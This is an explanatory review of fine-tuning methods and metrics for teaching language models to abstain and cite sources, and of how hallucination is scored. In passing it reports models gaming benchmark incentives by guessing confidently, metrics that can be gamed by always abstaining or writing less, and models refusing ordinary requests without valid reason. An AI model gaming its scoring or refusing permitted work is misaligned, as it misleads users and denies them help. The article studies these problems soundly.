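# Fine-tuning language models to abstain and cite sources in order to reduce hallucination

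## What goes wrong and what fine-tuning can change

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, each time computing the probability of every possible next word given the words so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Some of what they write is false, and the wording doesn't show which sentences are false. Researchers use the word *hallucination* for fluent statements that are false about the world, and for statements that aren't supported by the documents the model was given.

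One way to reduce hallucination is fine-tuning, in which developers take a model that already writes well and train it further on chosen examples or to raise a chosen score. They can train it to *abstain*, which means declining to answer all or part of a question because it lacks knowledge or evidence, not because the request is dangerous. They can also train it to cite checkable sources for its claims.

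### Errors about the world and errors against a document

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title with a year and a university, but all three titles and years were wrong. These are errors of world knowledge, meaning that the models had no document to consult and answered from what they had learned in training.

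A model can make errors about a document it was given. For example, it might summarise a patient's notes and write that the patient takes warfarin, when warfarin does not appear in the notes. According to *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, people who evaluate medical summaries count anything that does not follow from the source material as hallucination.

A sentence can be true even if its source doesn't support it. The patient may in fact take warfarin, for example, though the notes don't mention it. A faithful summary of a mistaken document, meanwhile, will be false about the world. A training method that fixes one problem therefore may not reduce the other, and a study's hallucination rate means little unless we know which one it counted. The older labels don't quite capture this distinction. As Kalai and colleagues use them, an *intrinsic* hallucination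 contradicts the user's prompt, and an *extrinsic* one contradicts the training data or external reality. Their intrinsic example is a miscount in which DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The invented warfarin is missing from the notes but doesn't contradict them.

### How training shapes an answer

Training usually begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Nothing in that text carries a label reading "true" or "false". One might expect that cleaning the text would solve the problem, but Kalai and colleagues show that it would not. They compare writing valid sentences with an easier job, telling valid sentences from invalid ones. Take a test set in which half the items are valid statements and half are random errors, and let the model's own probabilities do the sorting: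 anything it rates above a cutoff counts as valid. They prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text at that cutoff. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because every person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The δ term is also small because pretraining reduces it, which leaves the sorting error. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't sort valid statements from erroneous ones when it has barely seen the facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

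The proof's bound applies only to models whose probabilities still match the training text. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never hallucinates, but it imitates human writing very poorly. Abstention therefore has to come from a later stage, such as fine-tuning, that rewards something other than imitating the corpus.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) commonly comes next. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. This is the earliest stage at which they can add abstention data, which pairs questions the model fails with some version of "I don't know". They can also add citation data, in which answers quote or reference supplied passages. SFT's weakness is that it is still imitation. If the example answers state facts the model never learned, the model practises making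 confident claims without knowing the facts. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on new information lowered hallucination at first and raised it later.

*Preference optimisation* trains the model on pairs of answers instead of single example answers. A person or another model marks one answer in each pair as better, and training makes it more probable relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the most common form. For abstention, one pair might rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer, and another might rank a right answer above an unnecessary "I don't know". For citations, the better answer is the one whose sources support it.

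In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of high-scoring answers. The grader may be an automatic check against a known answer or a second model trained on human comparisons. Developers must decide how many points an abstention earns and whether a citation that fails a check lowers the score, choices that are less explicit in SFT.

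Kalai and colleagues credit later training stages such as DPO and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback with reducing some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But these stages can also make a model less *calibrated*. A model is calibrated if, for example, answers it gives 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This loss may be easy to correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a single adjustment to how sharply the probabilities peak made models trained on human feedback fairly well calibrated again on several tests.

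### Why guessing pays

Fine-tuning can teach models to abstain, but finished models still state guesses as fact. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how tests are scored. If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know", a model whose best guess has probability *p* of being right earns an average of *p* points by guessing and none by abstaining. Guessing is therefore never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, which is right one time in 365, has a higher expected score than abstaining. An ideal model that flags its uncertainty and never hallucinates would therefore score lower than the same model altered to guess when unsure.

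The proof is trivial, as the paper acknowledges, so the argument depends on the empirical claim that real tests work this way. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, which developers use to compare models. Nine graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale of 1 to 10, and they suspect that "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Giving the model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still the better way to score when the search finds no answer.

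OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, illustrates the point with SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions that sorts each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The article compares o4-mini, an older model, with gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small model of the GPT-5 generation. The last row below is calculated from the published figures.

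| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | about 54% | about 76% |

On a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, o4-mini places two points above the newer model, but it makes nearly three times as many errors. The newer model avoided many errors by abstaining, but the answers it did give are still not trustworthy, since more than half of them were wrong (bottom row).

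The table compares two different models, so it doesn't show how much of the difference in their results comes from training in abstention and how much from other changes. Extra reasoning time alone doesn't explain the difference either. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, o1-mini and o1-preview, which spend longer thinking before they answer, left more questions unattempted than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. OpenAI suggested that they might be using the extra reasoning to recognise gaps in their knowledge. But o4-mini also reasons before answering, and it abstained on 1% of questions.

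Benchmarks only measure finished models, and OpenAI grants that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed explanation is that benchmarks encourage guessing indirectly, because developers build and select models for their scores. This is plausible, but a survey of benchmarks is only evidence that the incentive exists and does not measure its effect. The link is much more direct in reinforcement learning. If the training reward is one for a right answer and zero otherwise, every update favours guessing over abstaining. Subtracting points for errors can make abstaining the better choice when the model is unsure.

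### Whether a model has anything to abstain on

Changing the reward helps only if the model has some signal of which questions it is likely to get wrong. Without one, fine-tuning could teach it to abstain at random, or on crude cues such as the length of the question, and abstaining would remove correct answers and errors in the same proportion as they occurred before.

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, gave early evidence that the signal exists. They studied models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are small and old by present standards. When they showed a model its own answer and asked whether it was true, the probability it assigned to "true" separated right answers from wrong ones, and separated them better in larger models. They then trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that "I know"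 the answer, which they called P(IK). The training target for each question was the fraction of the model's sampled answers that were right.

This worked well on the kind of question used in training but only partly on other kinds. Models trained on trivia could still predict to some degree which arithmetic and coding problems they would solve, but their probabilities were badly calibrated on those problems. P(IK) also rose when the researchers put a relevant source document before the question, although they had trained the model on questions without documents. This is encouraging for building one model that both abstains and answers from documents.

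Kadavath and colleagues raised the concern that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for anyone, and have little to do with what a particular model has learned. They compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so at least part of the signal is specific to the model, though the effect was modest. The researchers also found that replacing one of the options in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above" noticeably hurt both accuracy and calibration, so a model can evidently have the relevant information without being able to use it to reject every option offered.

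Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku switched others on or off as it answered. The researchers found a circuit, active by default, that leads the model to say it has too little information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates a "known entity" feature, which suppresses this circuit, and the model answers. The model declines a question about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, because the circuit stays active. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, the model claimed quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

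The same thing can happen without tampering. If a name is familiar but the model has no other facts about the person, familiarity alone may suppress the "can't answer" circuit, and the model then makes up an answer. On this account, the signal tracks whether the model recognizes the name, which only roughly indicates what it knows about the person. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, based on this finding, that the familiarity check runs separately from fact retrieval, so a model can respond sensibly to the limits of its knowledge without inspecting that knowledge. Anthropic's evidence comes from short prompts, and its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Claude models had also already been trained against hallucination, so the study can't show how much of the circuit existed before that training.

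Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why a model with such a signal answers anyway. They gave ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, both answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with passages that lacked the needed fact. Just before the model produced its first word, they subtracted the score of the most likely opening for an abstention (such as "Unsure") from the score of the most likely opening for an answer. The sign of the difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer (positive) or abstain (negative) in 97.6% of cases.

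For a randomly chosen pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, this margin ranked the two correctly about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Still, it favored answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those they examined. The components that push toward answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that push toward abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the accumulated push toward answering.

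When the researchers strengthened the late components by hand, moderate amplification cut answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised abstentions on *answerable* questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models already made both mistakes, and increasing abstention on all questions reduced one mistake but increased the other. A small separate classifier that read each component's contribution before the model summed them did better. It made decisions about whether to answer 12.2 points more accurate and reduced abstentions on answerable questions to 12.7%. The models therefore contained useful information that they did not fully use. The study does not show whether fine-tuning would help them use it, because the researchers did not change the models' weights. Their explanation of bluffing also covers only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to questions that do have an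 answer, such as the invented titles for Kalai's dissertation.

The two accounts of the mechanism do not fully agree. Anthropic describes a default of declining that familiarity switches off, while Nguyen and colleagues describe momentum toward answering that a late correction fails to stop. Different models, tests and training histories could explain the mismatch, and nobody has run both methods on the same system. Both accounts describe a signal that is better than chance but poorly connected to what the model finally writes, which is enough to make abstention a reasonable target for training. The signal does not require a large model either. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little of the language has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

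### How often a model errs and how much it matters

All the figures so far count errors, giving the same weight to a confident citation of a paper that does not exist as to a hedged date ("probably 1987") that is off by a year. The hedge warns readers that the date may be wrong, and they may look it up. The invented citation looks as if it has been checked, and a lawyer who puts one in a court filing may be penalized.

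Kalai and colleagues concede that their analysis "does not distinguish between errors of different magnitudes or degrees of uncertainty." It also treats a whole biography as one error whether it contains one falsehood or a dozen. Some evaluators have begun to grade errors instead of only counting them. *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* used a crude two-level scale. A language model answered questions about a patient from a written case, and two reviewers who knew the case checked its answers. When the model had invented a detail, the reviewers judged whether it was medically reasonable, and they counted only the unreasonable inventions as problematic hallucinations.

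Ranking training methods by error rate can give the opposite order from ranking them by the harm their errors cause. Suppose a model gives a hundred answers, ten of them with errors: eight hedged but wrong dates that each do one unit of harm, and two invented citations that each do fifty. (These harm values are made up for illustration.) Fine-tuning the model to abstain on those eight dates cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, but reduces total harm only from 108 to 100. Removing the two citations instead cuts the error rate only to 8%, but reduces total harm to 8.

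## Deciding what an error costs and how to measure it

Before training a model to abstain, developers have to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Every scoring rule sets this difference, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Ordinary accuracy sets it at zero, because wrong answers and abstentions both earn no points.

### A scoring rule with a price for errors

One simple rule makes the price explicit through a single number between 0 and 1, the *confidence threshold* τ (tau). A right answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong answer loses τ points, and an abstention earns 0. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, who use this rule for both training and testing, give the example of τ = 0.85, where a right answer earns 0.15 and a mistake costs 0.85. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns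 on average

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

Abstaining scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score only when *p* is greater than τ. At τ = 0 the rule becomes ordinary accuracy, which rewards guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule on another scale, with 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of τ/(1 − τ) for a wrong one. Dividing all the scores by 1 − τ doesn't change which choice is better, but it makes the penalty easier to interpret. One error cancels one right answer at τ = 0.5, three at 0.75 and nine at 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

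Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong and abstains on 10. Model B gets 45 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 50. Their total scores, or *utility*, are 60 − 90τ for A and 45 − 50τ for B.

| Threshold τ | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42 | 35 |
| 0.375 | 26.25 | 26.25 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.8 | −12 | 5 |

A is the better model when the penalty for errors is small, and B is better once τ passes 0.375. At τ = 0.8, A does worse than a program that always abstains. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put A first whatever the value of τ.

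These two models behave the same way whatever the threshold. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state τ in the instructions, so that a model can abstain more often when τ is higher. A single model could then be the best at every threshold. If the test doesn't state τ, no model can be best for everyone unless it is always right, and developers may reasonably complain that the penalty is arbitrary.

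A model may not use a threshold even when it is told what the threshold is. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave 12 openly available model checkpoints the stated rule at a threshold of 0.75. All 12 scored below a policy of always abstaining, with averages from −1.08 to −0.23 per question on a scale where a right answer earns 1. Raising the stated threshold barely changed how often they abstained, even when the instructions named abstention as an option. The OLMo 3 checkpoints abstained on 48–70% of questions and the Tulu 3 checkpoints on only 5–6%, but both groups lost points, so a high abstention rate alone is weak evidence that a model is following the rule. Some of the loss came from missing knowledge, since the checkpoints were right on only 35–61% of questions when forced to answer, and some came from poor decisions about when to answer. A negative score alone does not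 separate these two causes.

### Coverage, risk and the quality of confidence

Utility combines two quantities that are worth reporting separately. *Coverage* is the share of questions the model answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. With C right answers and E errors on N questions,

coverage = (C + E)/N

selective risk = E/(C + E)

utility per question = coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ)

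Model A has 90% coverage and 33% selective risk, while model B has 50% coverage and 10% selective risk. Utility, as defined in the last formula, is positive only when the share of answers that are right exceeds τ. A's utility is therefore zero or negative once τ reaches two thirds, while B's stays positive until τ reaches 0.9. Selective risk alone would be easy to game, because a model could answer only the question it was surest of. Selective risk is undefined for a model that answers nothing.

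Coverage and risk describe a model's decisions, while other measures, such as the *Brier score*, are used to evaluate the confidence behind them. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a model gives an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that gives an answer a probability of 90% scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

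*Calibration error* measures only how far a model is from being calibrated. The usual version, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and finds the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. It then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

A perfectly calibrated model can still be poor at deciding when to abstain. A model that gives 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A second model that gives 90% to half its answers and 30% to the other half, and is right at exactly those rates, is also perfectly calibrated and right 60% of the time overall. But at τ = 0.5 the first model answers everything and scores 10 points per 100 questions, while the second answers only the confident half and scores 20. The Brier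 score reflects this difference (0.24 against 0.15) because it depends on both calibration and how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, so a better Brier score doesn't prove better calibration.

### What a hallucination rate divides by

Published hallucination rates often can't be compared, even when everyone agrees on which answers were wrong, because studies divide the number of errors by different quantities.

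| Measure | Model A | Model B | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions answered (selective risk) | 33% | 10% | undefined |
| Wrong answers ÷ all responses that are not correct | 75% | 9% | 0% |

The bottom row follows Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It asks 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, gives the model no documents or search tools, and instructs it to answer only if confident. A second model sorts each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers in those four classes, then

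accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

This hallucination rate measures how often a model makes something up instead of admitting that it doesn't know, when it fails to produce the right answer. The measure is sensible but easy to misread. A model with 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never abstained when it should have. A model with 10 right answers, 45 wrong ones and 45 abstentions has a rate of 50%.

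The benchmark's launch results contain a milder case. Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 39% and 81%. These figures imply that, leaving aside partially correct answers, somewhat more than half of each model's answers were wrong. Haiku made far fewer errors because it answered far fewer questions, but an answer from Haiku was about as likely to mislead a reader as one from GPT-5.

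The Omniscience Index subtracts one point for an error and adds one for a right answer. This is the threshold rule at τ = 0.5 with the scores doubled, so A scores 30 and B scores 40. A partially correct answer counts the same as an abstention. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always abstained would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested. They consider this a minor problem in practice, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. It could become a larger problem if developers trained directly on the index, because a weak model could easily reach zero by always abstaining.

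Leaving abstentions out of the calculation can also change how models rank. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compared four models on medical tests, including MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, where Claude Fable 5 refused to answer 17.4% of the questions. It ranked last, with about 80% right, when refusals were counted as wrong, and first, at 96.6%, when they were left out. The model probably refused on safety grounds and not because it didn't know the answers, but both kinds of refusal affect the score in the same way. The 96.6% is also based on a different set of questions from the other models' scores, since they had to answer the ones Fable 5 skipped.

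### Long answers

Marking a whole biography or essay right or wrong throws away too much information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) instead splits a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and checks each against Wikipedia. A text's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and a model's score is the average over the prompts it responds to.

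The last condition removes refusals from the calculation. In Min and colleagues' evaluation, the 2023 version of ChatGPT responded to 85.8% of requests for a biography and scored 58.3%. Its score would have been 50% if each refusal had counted as a text with no supported facts, and about 64% if each had counted as fully supported. A FActScore should therefore be reported with the response rate, and anyone comparing two papers has to check that both left refusals out. FActScore also weights every fact equally, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a false criminal conviction.

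FActScore measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by writing less. VeriScore, a later measure used in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), adds a completeness term, which is the number of supported claims divided by K, a typical number of claims for that kind of prompt. It combines precision (P) and completeness (R) into an *F1 score*, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) objects that K isn't a true upper limit, so R can exceed 1, and reports precision alongside the number of supported claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports factuality, detail and abstention rate separately. Separate figures are less convenient for ranking models but much harder to game.

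All of this depends on recognising an abstention in ordinary prose. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* looks for a first-person pronoun in the opening sentence, which works for biographies but would fail for most other writing. *FactBench* (2024) found keyword methods unreliable and had GPT-4 Turbo identify refusals and sort them by reason. A quarter of Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusals turned out to have no valid reason. For instance, the model treated a request for studies on the interval between COVID vaccines as a request for medical advice.

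Some scorers have the opposite flaw and reward unnecessary refusals. *Eywa* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, reports that a standard scoring script for one memory benchmark could give credit for refusing an answerable question if the expected answer did not appear word for word in the retrieved text. *Eywa* instead gives every refusal of an answerable question a score of zero.

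### Whether a citation supports its claim

A citation can fail in several ways. The source may not exist, or it may exist but not support the sentence that cites it. The model may also write a sentence from memory and then attach a source that supports it, which makes the citation correct but not *faithful*. A program can often check easily whether a source exists by looking up its title or opening its link. But if this check were the only reward, the model would be rewarded for attaching any real paper to any claim.

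Most research on whether citations support their claims gives the model a numbered set of passages, so there is little doubt that the cited sources exist. The standard measures come from ALCE, the benchmark in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) describes *citation recall* as the percentage of sentences that follow from their cited passages. *Citation precision* is the percentage of citations that help support their sentences. If an answer has ten sentences and eight follow from the passages they cite, its recall is 80%. If it has twelve citations and three don't help support their sentences, its precision is 75%. Researchers usually make these judgments with an *entailment* model, which is trained to predict whether one text follows from another.

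Whether a claim is supported depends on the source, so a supported claim can still be false. Min and colleagues describe a false claim by PerplexityAI, a search-based system, that the film *Kick* had brought its director several debut awards. The claim matched a sentence in Wikipedia, but that sentence cited a news article that didn't support it, and a table on the same Wikipedia page listed only one award. A citation to Wikipedia would have passed the support test here.

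Neither recall nor precision shows whether the model should have answered at all. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, add this in their Trust-Score. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents for the model to answer from.) They call a question answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer. Trust-Score is the plain average of three F1-based parts:

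Trust-Score = (F1_GR + F1_AC + F1_GC)/3

The *grounded refusals* score, F1_GR, is the average of an F1 score for refusing and an F1 score for answering. For refusing, precision is the share of refusals that were on unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions the model refused. For answering, precision is the share of answers that were to answerable questions, and recall is the share of answerable questions the model answered. For example, if 60 of 100 questions are answerable and a model answers 45 of those plus 5 of the unanswerable ones, it refuses 50 questions, 35 of them unanswerable. Refusing then has precision 35/50 and recall 35/40, for an F1 of 0.78. Answering has precision 45/50 and recall 45/60, for an F1 of 0.82. The average is 0.80.

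*Answer correctness*, F1_AC, begins with a score for each question:

AC = (reference claims found in both the documents and the response)/(reference claims found in the documents)

Precision is the sum of AC over the questions that are both answerable and answered, divided by the number answered. Recall is the same sum divided by the number answerable. A correct claim gets no credit if it comes from the model's own knowledge and isn't in the documents. That is right for a system meant to report what is in a file, but Song and colleagues accept that in many other applications the model should use its own knowledge too.

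The *grounded citations* score, F1_GC, combines citation recall and precision over the questions the model answered. A statement's recall is 1 if its cited documents together support it, and 0 otherwise. A citation's precision is 0 only if the cited document does not support the statement *and* the remaining citations do. Read literally, this formula gives full precision to a single citation that supports nothing, because there are no other citations to support the statement. The statement's recall would still be 0, so the two figures should be read together.

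A model that refuses every question gets a low Trust-Score, but not zero. In one test, a small Qwen model that answered 0.05% of the questions scored 13.55 out of 100, all from the refusal part.

### Putting severity into the score

None of the measures so far gives a dangerous error more weight than a trivial one, unless someone changes τ or adds weights.

The most direct change is to raise τ on dangerous topics. A developer might use 0.5 for film trivia and 0.95 for drug doses, where one error would cancel 19 right answers. But topic is only a rough guide to harm. A question about a drug's maximum dose and one about the year it went on sale would both get the strict threshold. The method also needs a model whose behaviour changes with τ, and the behaviour of the 12 checkpoints did not change. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) claims that training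 can produce such a model, and notes that most earlier reward schemes build in a single level of risk tolerance. Kalai and colleagues think penalties matching real harm would be ideal but impractical, because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They would accept thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary but explicitly stated.

Choosing a high τ also means assuming that abstaining does no harm. If abstaining does harm worth *m* points, answering is better when p − τ > −m, or p > τ − m. In an emergency, *m* may be large, so the right threshold can be low even though errors are serious.

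In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical consultations, experts rated possible actions from 1 to 9 for appropriateness. The benchmark counts failing to recommend a clearly appropriate action as harm, as well as recommending a clearly inappropriate one. It weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24. These weights came from a search for values that kept the ranking of models stable, so they are not estimates of suffering.

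*A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026), a set of questions about images of battlefield first aid, uses much flatter weights. A mistake about bleeding, airways or breathing has a weight of 3, and one about documentation has a weight of 1. The risk-weighted hallucination rate is the total weight of the wrong answers divided by the number of questions answered. It can exceed 1 and is undefined for a model that answers nothing, so it should be reported with coverage.

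The choice of weights can decide the conclusion. In the earlier invented example of eight wrong dates and two fabricated citations, if a citation counts 3 times as much as a date, the dates are the larger problem, by 8 to 6. If it counts 24 times as much, the citations are, by 48 to 8. Nobody has measured which ratio is right, and it presumably differs between a school essay and a court filing. A score can also be called severity without measuring consequences. When Song and colleagues ranked bad answers for use as training data, they multiplied how badly an answer failed in each respect by how common that kind of failure was.

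Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, offers evidence that severity is worth measuring separately from error rate. Wang scored the answers of 21 open-weight models from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, but their errors differed in severity. In curves fitted to the upper end of the scale, the number of errors fell by a factor of about 4.5 with each extra point of severity for DeepSeek and about 13 for Ministral, so serious errors made up a larger share of DeepSeek's total.

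The finding comes from a preprint with one author, and several of its planned checks failed. For example, merging the nine severity levels into five almost destroyed the ranking of models. For most models, mistakes on easy questions also failed to predict the number of severe errors. The scale also measures how false a statement is, not how much damage it does. An invented detail about a minor poet can score 4, while a slightly wrong drug dose might score 1.

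Developers can avoid weighting errors by reporting results on high-stakes prompts separately. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) does something similar, with separate scores for health and law among its six domains. But the original benchmark includes questions such as how many arteries enter the lesser pelvis in adult men, where a wrong answer would rarely endanger anyone. The company's benchmark of legal work is stricter and gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Separate reporting leaves readers to decide whether a gain on one set outweighs a loss on another. It also leaves fewer questions in each set, so severe errors may be too rare to show up. A model that makes none on 300 prompts could still have a true severe-error rate of about 1%.

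### When the grader is wrong

Every number in this section depends on someone or something deciding whether an answer was right. *Exact matching*, the grader that takes the least effort to run, tidies up the text and accepts an answer only if it is identical to one on a list. Terven and colleagues checked 150 responses from their own experiment by hand and found that exact matching had marked 40 correct answers wrong. They had chosen the sample to include particular kinds of case, so 40 in 150 is not an estimate of the overall error rate. One person made the final judgments, starting from labels that ChatGPT had suggested.

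Marking right answers wrong lowers the scores of models that answer more by a larger amount. Each such mistake turns a gain of 1 − τ into a loss of τ, which lowers utility by one point at any threshold. Suppose that five of model A's 30 recorded errors and one of model B's five were really correct. At τ = 0.5, correcting the grades raises A's utility from 15 to 20 and B's from 20 to 21, so B's lead shrinks from five points to one.

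In training, a grader that rejects correct answers pushes a model to abstain. If it rejects a fraction *r* of them, an answer with true probability *p* earns credit with probability p(1 − r), so answering scores better than abstaining, on average, only when p > τ/(1 − r). With 10% of correct answers rejected and τ = 0.85, a model has to be more than 94% sure. At τ = 0.95 the required probability exceeds 1, so the model should never answer. A grader that accepts wrong answers encourages guessing.

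String matching can err in that direction too. Song and colleagues describe a question about how many state parks Virginia has, with a reference answer of 38. The retrieved document contained "38", but in a phrase about 38 miles of the Appalachian Trail. String matching alone would have labelled the question answerable from that document, so they confirm each match with an entailment model.

Language models are more flexible graders, but they also make errors. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader for AA-Omniscience because it agreed with human grading better than the other models they tried. Terven and colleagues tried a model as judge earlier in their work and rejected it after it got only 44 of 56 difficult cases right. Severity is even harder to grade. In Wang's study, pairs of model judges agreed poorly on the 0–4 scale (a reliability of 0.37, where 1 is perfect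 agreement), while single human raters reached 0.66.

For citations, ALCE's automatic grader agreed with people on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. When it flagged a citation as irrelevant, people agreed only 66.1% of the time, largely because it failed to detect partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) shows how this happens when one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports only its second half. The second citation is reasonable, but ALCE's rule marks it as redundant.

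Changing the rule for scoring citations can change which system looks better. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same outputs with ALCE's measures and with a revised version. Under ALCE, GPT-3.5-turbo's citation precision was 39.5%, compared with 61.6% for Llama 2 7B, a small open model. Under the revised measure, GPT-3.5-turbo led by 72.3% to 70.3%.

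Grading errors sometimes have less effect on comparisons between two methods that share a grader. When Terven and colleagues corrected the grades by hand, the gap between their two main ways of choosing which answers to release barely changed on the first set of questions, from 0.0183 to 0.0180 points per question. Comparisons with a model that never answers are more sensitive to these errors, because exact matching can mark a correct answer wrong but can't wrongly penalize an abstention. On the second set of questions, the corrections raised the better method's utility from −0.012 to −0.004, about two thirds of the way to the zero that a model scores by never answering.

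## Building supervised data that teaches a model to say "I don't know"

The most direct way to teach abstention is to show the model examples of it. Developers start with questions that have reference answers, find out which ones the model already gets right, and write training examples in which it answers those and abstains on the rest:

1. Ask the model each question, without documents or search.
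2. Grade its answers against the reference answers.
3. If the model was right, pair the question with the correct answer.
4. If it was wrong, pair the question with a sentence such as "I don't know".
5. Fine-tune the model on these pairs.

A *known* question is one the model answers correctly before fine-tuning, by whatever test the researchers choose. Step 5 is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the data doesn't include the reasons for abstaining. Researchers hope the model will learn to abstain based on the internal signal of likely error that Kadavath and colleagues found, because that signal separates known from unknown questions better than the questions' wording does.

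The grades therefore have to come from the model being trained. If a developer grades a large model's answers and trains a small model on the result, the small model learns to answer confidently even when it doesn't know the answer, because some of its targets are answers only the large model knew. A model that knows more than the graded one learns to withhold answers it could have given. *ConfQA* (2025), a Meta study covered below, includes an extreme version of the first mistake. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B on the reference answer to every question, whether or not the model had got it right. Its errors on SimpleQA rose from 35% to 68%, and its abstentions fell from 48% to 14%.

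### How many right answers count as knowing

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used the simplest test, grading one answer per question, on early LLaMA-type models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. In their main version, every training example included the reference answer, then a question about whether the model was sure, then "I am sure" or "I am unsure" depending on the grade. After training, they ranked answers by confidence, combining the probability of "I am sure" with the probability of the answer itself.

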